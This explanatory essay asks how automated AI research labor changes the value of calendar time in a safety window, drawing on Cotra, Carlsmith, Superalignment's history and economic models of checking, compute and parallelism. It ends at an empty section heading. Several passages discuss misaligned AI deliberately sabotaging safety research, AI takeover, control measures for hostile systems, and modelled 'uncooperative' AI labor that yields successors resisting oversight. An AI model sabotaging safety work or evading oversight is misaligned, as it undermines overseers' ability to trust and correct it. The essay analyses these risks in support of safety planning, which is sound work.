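# How automated AI research labor changes the value of calendar time in a safety window

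## Safety windows, and the plan to fill them with AI research

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to find out whether they do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, uses "alignment" to mean ensuring that its Claude models do not cause harm of their own accord and act consistently with the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Much of the daily work is like any other machine learning. A researcher trains a model, tests it, reads the transcripts, changes the training data and tries again. Other parts involve more argument than experiment, such as working out what would count as good evidence that a system far more capable than its makers is safe.

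Safety researchers hope to finish their work before AI systems become too capable to control. A safety window is the period when AI can greatly speed up safety research and people can still control the AI. Its length is measured in calendar time, meaning the days or months that pass regardless of how much work gets done.

When people do the research, the amount they finish in a window depends almost entirely on its length. Suppose 50 people work on safety throughout a window. Three months give them 150 researcher-months (a researcher-month is the work one human researcher does in a month), and twelve months give them 600. Alignment specialists are scarce and slow to train, so the headcount barely changes, and getting more research done requires keeping the window open longer.

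AI research labor is research that AI systems do, which a laboratory obtains with computing power instead of salaries. It changes the value of calendar time in a safety window. A laboratory with enough chips can run four times as many copies of a model next week, and three months at that rate contain as many researcher-months as a year at the old one. Whether twelve months are still worth four times as much as three depends on how much computing power goes to safety work, how far people can trust the results, and whether the research can be done in parallel, since some findings have to wait for others.

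### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described such a window at length in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026. Cotra had led grantmaking in technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

She uses "crunch time" for the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but can still be controlled. In her scenario it begins when AI systems have automated all or almost all research and development at the leading laboratory. Progress once expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems might not be very dangerous at first, but their successors soon could be. On the default path she describes, a superintelligence that could easily take over the world arrives about twelve months after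 AI research is automated. That figure is a rough judgement, and elsewhere in the conversation she says six or eighteen months.

She proposes redirecting as much AI labor as possible from building stronger AI to work that protects people from it. The other projects depend on alignment research, because they need AI systems that do what people ask. She would also have the systems find and patch software flaws before attackers discover them, speed up the detection of new pathogens and the manufacture of protective equipment, and help governments and publics reach agreements they can accept.

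Cotra concedes that this sounds like expecting the source of a problem to solve it, but answers that people have often used general-purpose technologies to address the problems those technologies created. Cars gave criminals new opportunities, for example, but the police got cars too. The comparison supports using AI in the same way, but it gives little reassurance that there will be enough time, because cars did not accelerate every other technology at once and society had decades to adjust to them.

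### What the plan requires

The plan only makes sense if there is a period when AI systems transform safety research but don't yet pose an unacceptable risk. Cotra says people must also be able to notice this window approaching, and it must last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows AI development down. If a system crosses some threshold of generality and becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks, people won't have time to redirect AI labor, and they probably won't notice until it is too late.

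Outsiders may find the acceleration hard to notice, because a company could see its own research speed up and not disclose it. Benchmark scores are of limited help, since models keep reaching the top of each test before the results reveal much about danger. Cotra thinks the clearest signal is a company observing that it discovers things faster than before, but that signal comes late. She would like companies to regularly publish earlier signals, such as the share of their code changes that AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed.

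The plan could also fail if AI abilities arrive in the wrong order. Cotra imagines systems that are superb at AI development but poor at everything else, including safety research that closely resembles it. Her interviewer objected that such a narrow system poses little threat in itself. She agreed that the danger might appear only at the end, when the narrow systems find a training method that produces a general one. In that scenario, everyone would have known for months that crunch time had come, but the AI labor available in those months would have been useless for protection.

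She thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem for alignment. Much of safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning, and the people she knew who were getting large speedups from AI in 2025 were safety researchers. That evidence is anecdotal, but it fits how AI is trained. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks where success shows quickly, such as writing code, which either runs or does not. She expects AI to do worse the further a task is from such work, so it may lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. At crunch time, systems that are good at AI development can be used to improve other systems at whatever those systems do badly, though that also uses up some of the window.

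### Trust, and the choice to spend the labor on safety

A laboratory could have all this labor and still be unable to use it, because an AI system that does not share its developers' aims might do poor safety work on purpose. Cotra's interviewer suggested that this worry applies especially to alignment research, where people would be asking a possibly misaligned system to investigate itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have just as much reason to sabotage biodefence work.

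Trust here means justified reliance on AI-produced research. The more of it people have, the less they need to check a result before using it. Cotra sees a dilemma in building this trust, because constantly checking everything slows the research down, while stopping without good grounds may give the AI systems the power to take over. She proposes combining alignment methods with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control techniques, which aim to get useful work safely out of a system that might be hostile. She is fairly optimistic that these will suffice for early systems.

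In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to check the research. Reviewers can evaluate the output, such as an experiment and its analysis, or the process that produced it. To evaluate the process, they might study how the AI system behaves on tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and ask whether its good behavior will carry over to harder ones. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Carlsmith also points out that human review need not hold up the work, because people could evaluate research as the systems produce it and step in only when they find a problem.

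That helps as long as the reviewers can keep pace. Checking capacity is the amount of AI-produced research that people, with their tools, can reliably check in a given time. Suppose a laboratory can check 50 researcher-months of AI work each month and uses only checked work. It then ends a three-month window with 150 usable researcher-months and a twelve-month window with 600, however many copies of the model it runs. These are the same totals as for the 50 human researchers, so calendar time matters as much as it did before automation.

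Cotra thinks the companies probably won't redirect much AI labor to safety, and guesses that this is why the plan would fail. Wiblin notes in his introduction to the interview that none of them has committed to moving a specific fraction of its AI labor to safety during crunch time, when competition would be most intense. Cotra imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps 100 work on safety. Those 100 would complete 1,200 person-months of work in a year, while a tenth of the workforce would complete 30,000 in three months. If all the work were usable, the company would get far more safety research by raising the share to a tenth than by extending the window from three months to a year.

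### Why she would still slow down

Even so, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan is compatible with pausing at the brink of an intelligence explosion (her term for the runaway acceleration that follows automated AI research). She hopes the world would pause there, because she thinks twelve months is not enough to get everything in order. She would vote to stretch the transition to ten years or longer if there were a clear early warning. She would rather people advanced gradually throughout that time than stopped for a decade and then jumped ahead.

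In Cotra's account, much of the purpose of a slowdown would be to do AI research. By default, almost all AI labor goes into making better AI, more of it, and more chips to run it on. A full stop would cut that share to zero, but a pause could also reduce it only partway. The labor this frees could then be used for other work during the pause. Cotra even thinks it might be worth advancing capabilities a little during a slowdown, if developers could tilt the advance toward something like biodefence and the resulting systems remained controllable.

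Some of her reasons for wanting time don't depend on the supply of research. Factories take time to build. An AI system might draft a good agreement between the United States and China in an afternoon, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. Running more copies of the AI system would not shorten those steps by much.

Carlsmith also considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, but he doubts that the world will manage much of it, and a sustained global pause seems to him especially hard to achieve. If there is only a little restraint, he thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether people can safely automate alignment research. In his worst case, fast AI labor advances capabilities while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

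### From a minimal product to Superalignment

The plan predates Cotra's interview by several years. In 2022 Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. He thought alignment had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let an organisation make progress by spending money on computing. He also saw the main drawback, that a system able to do this work would be similar to one that speeds up AI development in general.

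Carlsmith later defended the proposal more simply, arguing that building a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research system first and have its help with the rest. This approach might also succeed where building the superintelligence directly fails. The argument shows that starting with the research system is at least as feasible in principle. Carlsmith also believes it is much easier in practice, but admits that this is open to dispute.

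OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing. The term now usually means an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. The team planned to train its first automated researcher using AI systems that help people evaluate work they find hard to judge, and then to search it automatically for bad behavior. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023.

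The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received close to the promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had said publicly that his team sometimes struggled for computing. If these accounts are right, Superalignment offers little evidence on whether computing power can be turned into alignment research, because the team never had enough of it to try.

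### The plan in 2026

Leike kept this goal when he moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the automated alignment researcher is now "in sight". He is aiming for a model that matches human researchers at alignment work and is aligned enough that they trust it more than themselves to do that work well. He reports that during 2025 Claude went from writing little of his colleagues' research code to writing almost all of it, and took over most transcript reading. In an informal poll late that year, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. By that measure, AI labor was already worth a fair number of people but was far from replacing the team. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria. He considers alignment research as a whole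 to be one of these tasks, though he thinks many of its parts are measurable.

The company's later publications treat automation as a way for safety work to keep up with AI development. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether language models, which already help build their successors, could give alignment researchers as much help and even help align themselves. By August, Anthropic was describing a future in which Claude surpasses the best human researchers at this work and might then directly align its stronger successors.

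The public evidence for the other two companies is thinner. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists a group for automated alignment research among Google DeepMind's safety teams. The evidence for OpenAI is Cotra's reading of its public plans. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely more on AI for safety as the systems improve, some more explicitly than others. She was describing stated intentions as of October 2025, not how much labor any of them had assigned.

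In a June 2026 report, Anthropic considered a scenario in which models become able to improve themselves fully. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, available computing would then set the pace of progress almost entirely, and people would move toward oversight and verification. But the company also wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, partly so that alignment research can keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

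## Models of what a month is worth when computing supplies the labor

Fifty researchers working for a year supply 600 researcher-months, and the same multiplication works for AI labor. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing to run the equivalent of 5,000 AI researchers alongside its fifty people. Together they supply 5,050 researcher-months every month, or 15,150 in three months. On paper, that is about 25 times as much research as the fifty people would do in a year without AI.

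That figure counts the work done. A safety team also needs to be able to use the work, and several things can prevent that.

### Three limits on usable research

A better model caps the monthly rate of usable results at the smallest of three limits:

usable research per month = min(labor, research that the experiment computing can support, checking capacity)

Labor is all the work that people and AI systems can supply. Computing for experiments matters because an AI researcher with a good idea produces little without chips to test it on. Checking capacity limits the amount of usable work because only checked work counts as usable.

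These limits can reduce the total substantially. Suppose a person needs 0.05 of a month, about one working day, to check one AI researcher-month, and the laboratory has plenty of computing for experiments. If all fifty people stop their own research and check full time, they can check 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 AI researcher-months each month. The three-month window then yields 3,000 usable researcher-months instead of 15,150. The AI systems produce another 12,000 that nobody has time to check.

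Checking AI work is still the best use of human researchers' time, because a month of checking makes twenty months of AI work usable, while a month of a person's own research adds only one. But each person can contribute at most twenty months of work per month, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of ceiling in computing. If 5% of a program has to run one step at a time, adding processors can never make it more than twenty times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that processors cannot share.

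The table shows what three changes would add to a three-month window. The two columns assume different numbers of AI researchers. In both, the fifty people spend their time checking AI research, each AI researcher-month takes 0.05 of a person's month to check, and only checked research counts. "Twice the computing" doubles both the number of AI researchers and the computing for experiments.

| | Labor binds (500 AI researchers) | Checking binds (5,000 AI researchers) |
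|---|---|---|
| Usable researcher-months at the start | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| One more month | +500 | +1,000 |
| Twice the computing | +1,500 | 0 |
| Half the checking cost | 0 | +3,000 |

With 500 AI researchers, doubling the computing adds as much as three extra months would, so the laboratory can make up for a shortage of time by buying more computing. With 5,000, more computing adds nothing, and calendar time becomes valuable again. Each month then provides 1,000 researcher-months of work, compared with fifty when people worked alone, so losing a month means losing more research. The change happens at 1,000 AI researchers, when the checkers become fully occupied.

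The example holds the cost of checking constant, which may be too optimistic. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task falls as computing grows, but the cost of verifying the result rises, because feedback takes longer to arrive and experts who can judge the work become scarcer. In that account, firms still come under pressure to deploy unverified work, and hidden risks accumulate. A laboratory in a hurry would be under the same pressure to use the 12,000 unchecked researcher-months in the example.

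### How far labor can replace computing for experiments

A strict minimum is too harsh a model of experiment computing. Researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments, stop the failures early, or think harder about which experiment to run. Economists describe this partial replacement with production functions, formulas that turn quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A simple one is

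output = 2KL / (K + L)

where K is computing for experiments and L is research labor. With K = L = 1, output is 1. Doubling labor raises it to 1.33, ten times the labor gives 1.82, and a hundred times gives 1.98. Unlimited labor brings output as close to 2 as anyone likes but never past it. Doubling the labor and the computing together reaches 2 immediately.

This formula belongs to a family in which the two inputs replace each other more or less easily. With equal weights on both, the family is

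output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and ρ = −1 gives the formula above. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how far a cost-minimising firm shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed computing puts a ceiling on output. The next table gives the result of multiplying labor by a hundred from K = L = 1 while computing stays the same.

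| σ | ρ | Output with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | None |

A laboratory planning a safety window would want to know which row applies to it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, starts from estimates for the wider economy, which put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Applied to AI research, an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing would mean that AI software could never progress more than about six times faster than today on the same computing, however many AI researchers a company added.

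Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to automated AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automating research could multiply labor by many thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of workers also becoming smarter or thinking faster. Firms also reorganise when one input becomes abundant, which may be why estimates over longer periods show easier substitution, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks. Forethought's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

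That guess relies heavily on a judgement that the lower ceilings are implausible, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Forethought labels the whole note as rough. But the choice of value within the guessed range matters less early on than the ceilings suggest. With a hundred times the labor, output rises sixfold at −0.2 and tenfold at 0. The two results differ greatly only after labor has grown by several more factors of ten.

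### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor in AI research. They used data on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, to see how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to labor. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

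Their first version of the model uses raw computing as the input and gives σ = 2.58, so labor and computing are strong substitutes. The second version instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In the table above, a hundredfold increase in labor therefore multiplies output by 35 under the first estimate and doesn't change it if σ is zero, as the second suggests.

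The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the size of an experiment grew. Per calculation, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of their spending fell, as expected if computing can replace labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative.

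Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing were the correct input. But the version based on experiments has weaker data. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong".

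The ratio is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would barely affect the estimates if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Forethought thinks it fell, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. Algorithms progressed steadily over the same years, and Forethought takes this as evidence that near-frontier experiments are not the bottleneck.

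Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks agree with their main results for the experiments version but less so for the raw-computing version, although the paper reports agreement for both. In the raw-computing version, restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

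Another approach uses companies' spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input that takes two-thirds of the money should account for about two-thirds of the response when all inputs grow. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computing's share of research spending at roughly that level. They then assume σ = 1, which gives labor an exponent of one third. Doubling labor then raises research input by 26%, and multiplying labor by 100 raises it less than fivefold. This is a middle case only because they assume σ = 1, which the spending share cannot confirm.

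Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing from outside. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they infer that tripling efficiency requires about three times the research effort. Tripled efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

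Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point of model improvement. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when the company's models had gained about 16 points since it launched its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also see the gain per point rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

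All this evidence concerns research that makes AI more capable. Safety research could belong in a different row of the table, and probably belongs in several. Reading transcripts for signs of deception takes little experimental computing, while testing whether a training method still works on the largest models takes a great deal. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If AI speeds up only the transcript reading, the overall pace of safety research soon depends on the work that AI hasn't sped up.

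Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to produce "growth spurts" in AI development, in which progress jumps while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the parts it can't improve. A safety programme could follow the same pattern. If a laboratory's research output tripled in the first month of a window, it would be wrong to estimate a year's output by multiplying that month's by twelve.

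### When more researchers repeat one another's work

Even with unlimited chips and instant checking, a thousand researchers working for one month may achieve less than a hundred working for ten, because some of the thousand will try the same idea at the same time. Economists model this by making the rate of progress proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". When λ is 1, there is no penalty. When it is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress.

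The penalty falls on researchers who work at the same time, so it bears directly on the value of calendar time. Over a window of T months, output is N^λ × T. Writing W for the total researcher-months, N × T, gives

output = W^λ × T^(1−λ)

At λ = 1, output depends only on the total number of researcher-months, whether the laboratory supplies them over three months or twelve. At any lower value, the same total produces more if spread over a longer time. With 600 researcher-months and λ = 0.5, 50 researchers working for twelve months achieve twice as much as 200 working for three. To match the twelve-month output in three months, the laboratory would need 800 researchers, sixteen times as many as the original 50.

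Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu include the penalty in their model but leave estimating its size to later work, so the 0.5 here is only an example.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even this formula overstates what very large numbers of researchers could achieve. With any λ above zero, it implies that a laboratory could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill had raised the same objection to the standard model, pointing out that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not produce infinite software progress in five minutes.

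Trammell's alternative is also a minimum, like the one at the start of this section. Effective research input is the scarcer of the raw inputs and the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. His examples include a good simulator of a factory line, which lets engineers test several changes at once, and Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. He thinks this technology has rarely been the main constraint so far, because the shortage of researchers has limited progress first. Automation could change that by increasing the number of researchers much faster than it improves the means of organising them.

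New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing copies have learned, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, though today's are much less varied than human teams of the same size.

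Small experiments with AI agents show both the duplication and how coordination can reduce it. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), several AI workers tried to improve software that reads XML files, and an advisor agent normally gave each worker its own task. When the experimenters withheld those assignments, three workers independently wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of their attempts improved the score. Workers duplicated effort in similar ways in the two other runs without assignments.

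*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that write GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out a chip's calculations. Agents that shared their results and had specialised roles produced kernels with 1.9–27.5% lower delay than agents exploring independently. Compared with sharing alone, sharing with specialised roles cut the delay by 1.3–33.9%, so sharing alone did not account for the gain. These results suggest that a laboratory can raise λ somewhat by organising the work better. They don't give a value of λ for safety research, because the range is wide and writing fast kernels is unusually easy to divide and score.

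Trammell proposes measuring the penalty by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time. He suggests having them improve the training of a small language model and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Safety researchers could run the same test with a safety problem to estimate how many AI researchers they could usefully employ in a three-month window.

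### Why the last month supplies more than the first

The discussion so far has assumed that each month of the window supplies the same amount of AI labor. In practice, the supply would probably grow throughout the window as the laboratory acquired chips and made its models cheaper to run. If AI labor doubles every four months, the first month of a year supplies 2.7% of the year's total and the last supplies 18%. The final four months together supply 57%.

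The assumption that AI labor doubles every four months is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. If a laboratory's own computing kept pace and the efficiency gains applied fully to running models, its AI labor would grow about tenfold a year, slightly faster than doubling every four months. EleutherAI, an AI research group, uses a slower rate in its model of whether people keep control of advanced AI. Once AI labor contributes as much as people do in that model, it takes about five months to double and 1.4 years to grow tenfold.

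A single laboratory can move much faster than either for a time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, doubling about every 27 days. That share probably started very small and cannot keep growing so fast for long, but a laboratory that shifts its computing to AI labor during a safety window might see a similar burst.

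The value of extra time depends on when it comes, because the supply of AI labor grows over the year. A thirteenth month at the end of the year would add about 22% to the year's AI labor if growth continued, and 18% if a pause in development froze the supply at its latest level. Starting the same program a month earlier, when there was less AI labor, would add only about 2%. Measured by labor alone, extra time is most valuable at the end of the window, when the AI systems are most useful and probably most dangerous.

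The other limits narrow the gap in value between early and late months. Suppose the laboratory with fifty checkers begins the year with 500 AI researchers and doubles them every four months. It reaches its checking limit of 1,000 after four months, and every later month yields the same 1,000 usable researcher-months. The last month is then worth only twice as much as the first, although it supplies nearly seven times the AI labor. A shortage of computing for experiments has a similar effect. If research output rises with the cube root of labor, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, the first month yields 6% of the year's research and the last yields 11%.

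AI labor may also be less trustworthy in the late months. EleutherAI divides it into cooperative work, which tends to produce successors that people can oversee, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce successors that resist oversight. Cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative ones, which people and other cooperative systems try to find and correct. Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about a quarter of all AI labor. Among the simulated futures that go badly, this share passes 20% when AI labor is ten times human labor in the median case, and when it is only twice human labor in the fastest cases.

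EleutherAI presents this model as a proof of concept with very uncertain inputs. For example, the model assumes that all AI misbehavior spreads to successor models, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. Still, the model shows why adding up researcher-months could mislead a laboratory toward the end of a window. If AIs are uncooperative in a fifth of their work and nobody knows which fifth, people may have to check all of it more closely. In the earlier example, raising the checking time from 0.05 to 0.1 of a month would cut usable output from 1,000 researcher-months a month to 500, regardless of how the supply of AI labor changed.

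### Whether AI help adds or multiplies

People disagree about whether safety research done now matters if most AI labor arrives late. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post on alignment research, traces the disagreement to two models of how AI helps. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and the contributions of people and AI systems add up. Fifty people working for a year before the window contribute 600 researcher-months, far fewer than the 15,000 that AI systems could supply in three months. People who hold this view have good reason to spend the time before the window on something else, such as making sure there will be a window.

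In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI systems carry out, and how well they do this determines how much of the research is useful. Doubling either human understanding or AI labor doubles the result. The post suggests, as an illustration, that each unit of research skill people build today could be worth ten times as much in crunch time. This reasoning is a strong argument for doing alignment research now, even if AI systems will later redo most of the experiments.

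The model with three limits covers both cases. When labor is the limit, human and AI researcher-months add up, and a few hundred more from people hardly matter. When checking is the limit, usable output is the number of checkers multiplied by the amount each can check, so faster checking raises the total. Suppose five people spend the year before the window on better checking methods, and cut the time needed to check one AI researcher-month from 0.05 to 0.04 of a month. The fifty checkers can then handle 1,250 AI researcher-months a month instead of 1,000, which adds 750 over a three-month window. The same five people could have done 60 researcher-months of ordinary research in that year.

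People replying to the post disagreed about which skills act as multipliers. One argued that the bottleneck will soon shift from expertise in a particular problem to oversight good enough to let a laboratory use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. In this view, researchers should work on monitoring, control and debate between AI systems, where progress would also help everyone else's research.

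The response was that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research. The defender of oversight work replied that a laboratory only needs to compare particular models in particular uses, and could treat deployment plans as equally risky if they worry its safety team equally. That makes the comparison practical, but its accuracy then depends on the team's judgement, which restores some of the argument for deep expertise.

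Another person replied that they find language models useful only for questions they can almost answer already, where they can quickly spot a wrong answer and recognise the right one when it finally comes after several convincing wrong ones. This is one person's experience with the models of the time, but it shows how expertise could make checking easier. It also suggests that the multiplier could be negative when someone can't tell good answers from bad ones and acts on the bad ones.

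One participant sorted the work worth doing before crunch time by how much AI will help with it. Some problems, including oversight, need solutions before a laboratory can safely use AI labor. Others, such as conceptual questions and policy, will probably stay slow even with AI help, so people should start on them early. A few years of human effort might also make it possible for AI to speed up work on some problems where it otherwise couldn't. An hour spent on those problems adds little at the time, but it lets thousands of AI researchers contribute later.

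## Research steps that still take time, and windows that automation shortens

Some research doesn't go faster when a laboratory adds researchers, because each step needs the result of the one before. If a project has k such steps and each takes at least d days, the whole project takes at least k × d days. Six steps of three weeks each take 18 weeks, so a laboratory with a 13-week window would run out of time during the fifth step, whether it had ten AI researchers or ten thousand.

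### Ways to shorten a chain

How much AI can shorten this chain depends on what takes up the three weeks in each step. Suppose researchers spend one week designing the experiment and interpreting its results, and training and testing the model takes the other two. If AI researchers did the design and interpretation in an hour, the project would take just over 12 weeks and fit in the window. If that work took only three of the 21 days, removing it would still leave 108 days, or more than 15 weeks.

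Smaller experiments reduce running time, which faster thinking can't do. Suppose a small model shows in two days an effect that a large one takes two weeks to show. If the laboratory ran the first five steps on the small model and only the last on the large one, people could do all the thinking at their own speed and finish in 66 days, a little over nine weeks. But the effect might change with model size, and the laboratory would discover this only at the last step, with less than four weeks left to repeat anything.

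Starting early also works, as long as the first steps don't need AI systems that only become available when the window opens. A team that finishes two steps beforehand has four left, which take 12 weeks at the old pace.

A laboratory can also use extra computing to save time by running experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose a project has six steps of three weeks each, and each step has three possible outcomes that call for different next experiments. While the first step runs, the laboratory could run all three versions of the second and keep the one that matches the first result. Working through the steps in pairs this way, it would finish in nine weeks instead of 18, with 12 experiments instead of six. Running all six steps at once would take only three weeks but require 364 experiments. This method works only if researchers can list the possible results in advance,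 which they can't do in the most uncertain research.

### Serial and parallel research

The distinction between serial and parallel alignment research comes from *A note about differential technological development* (2022) by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment work. In his simplified example, aligning a general AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel and divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 are serial and form four pieces that each take at least 25 calendar years. If the AI system is 26 years away, a project that completes all the parallel research but brings the system two years closer makes success impossible, because the system will arrive in 24 years, before the serial pieces can be finished.

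Soares counts observing how AI systems behave as parallel work, since many people can make observations at the same time. He counts theory as serial work, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Cotra made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about AI systems that do research. If a deep problem takes three or four leaps, a hundred AI systems can search for the first insight together, and once one finds it, all hundred can start looking for the second, but they still have to go through every round.

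These steps consist mostly of thinking, so the speed of each AI researcher matters much more than the number of copies. A researcher who thought fifty times as fast as a person could finish one of Soares's 25-year pieces in six months, and one who thought a hundred times as fast could finish it in three. More computing power can't raise that speed indefinitely, because language models write one word or fragment at a time. As Wiblin pointed out to Cotra, doubling the computing power doesn't keep halving the time an answer takes.

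Soares also gives a reason for delay that has little to do with thinking speed. In the worst case, a field needs a new generation of researchers who learn a half-finished theory while young enough to see past it. An AI laboratory could train a new model on that theory in months instead of decades. It is an open question whether the model would spot the theory's mistakes or absorb them.

Some people who replied to Soares thought he had made alignment look more serial than it is. One said that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering work is easy to divide among many people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. A defender of Soares's note answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone does. Another person suggested that some experimental work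 is serial too, since researchers had to learn how to interpret transformers (the type of network behind current language models) before they could build on one another's findings.

Theory is probably more serial than experiment, but many projects mix the two. The 25-year figure is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how long the chains of serial steps in alignment research are. If the main obstacle is a missing concept, small experiments may do little to shorten the wait, although one person replying to Soares argued that people reason badly without feedback from reality. Human theorists can shorten a chain by finding the first insight before the window opens.

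### Failures that take days to appear

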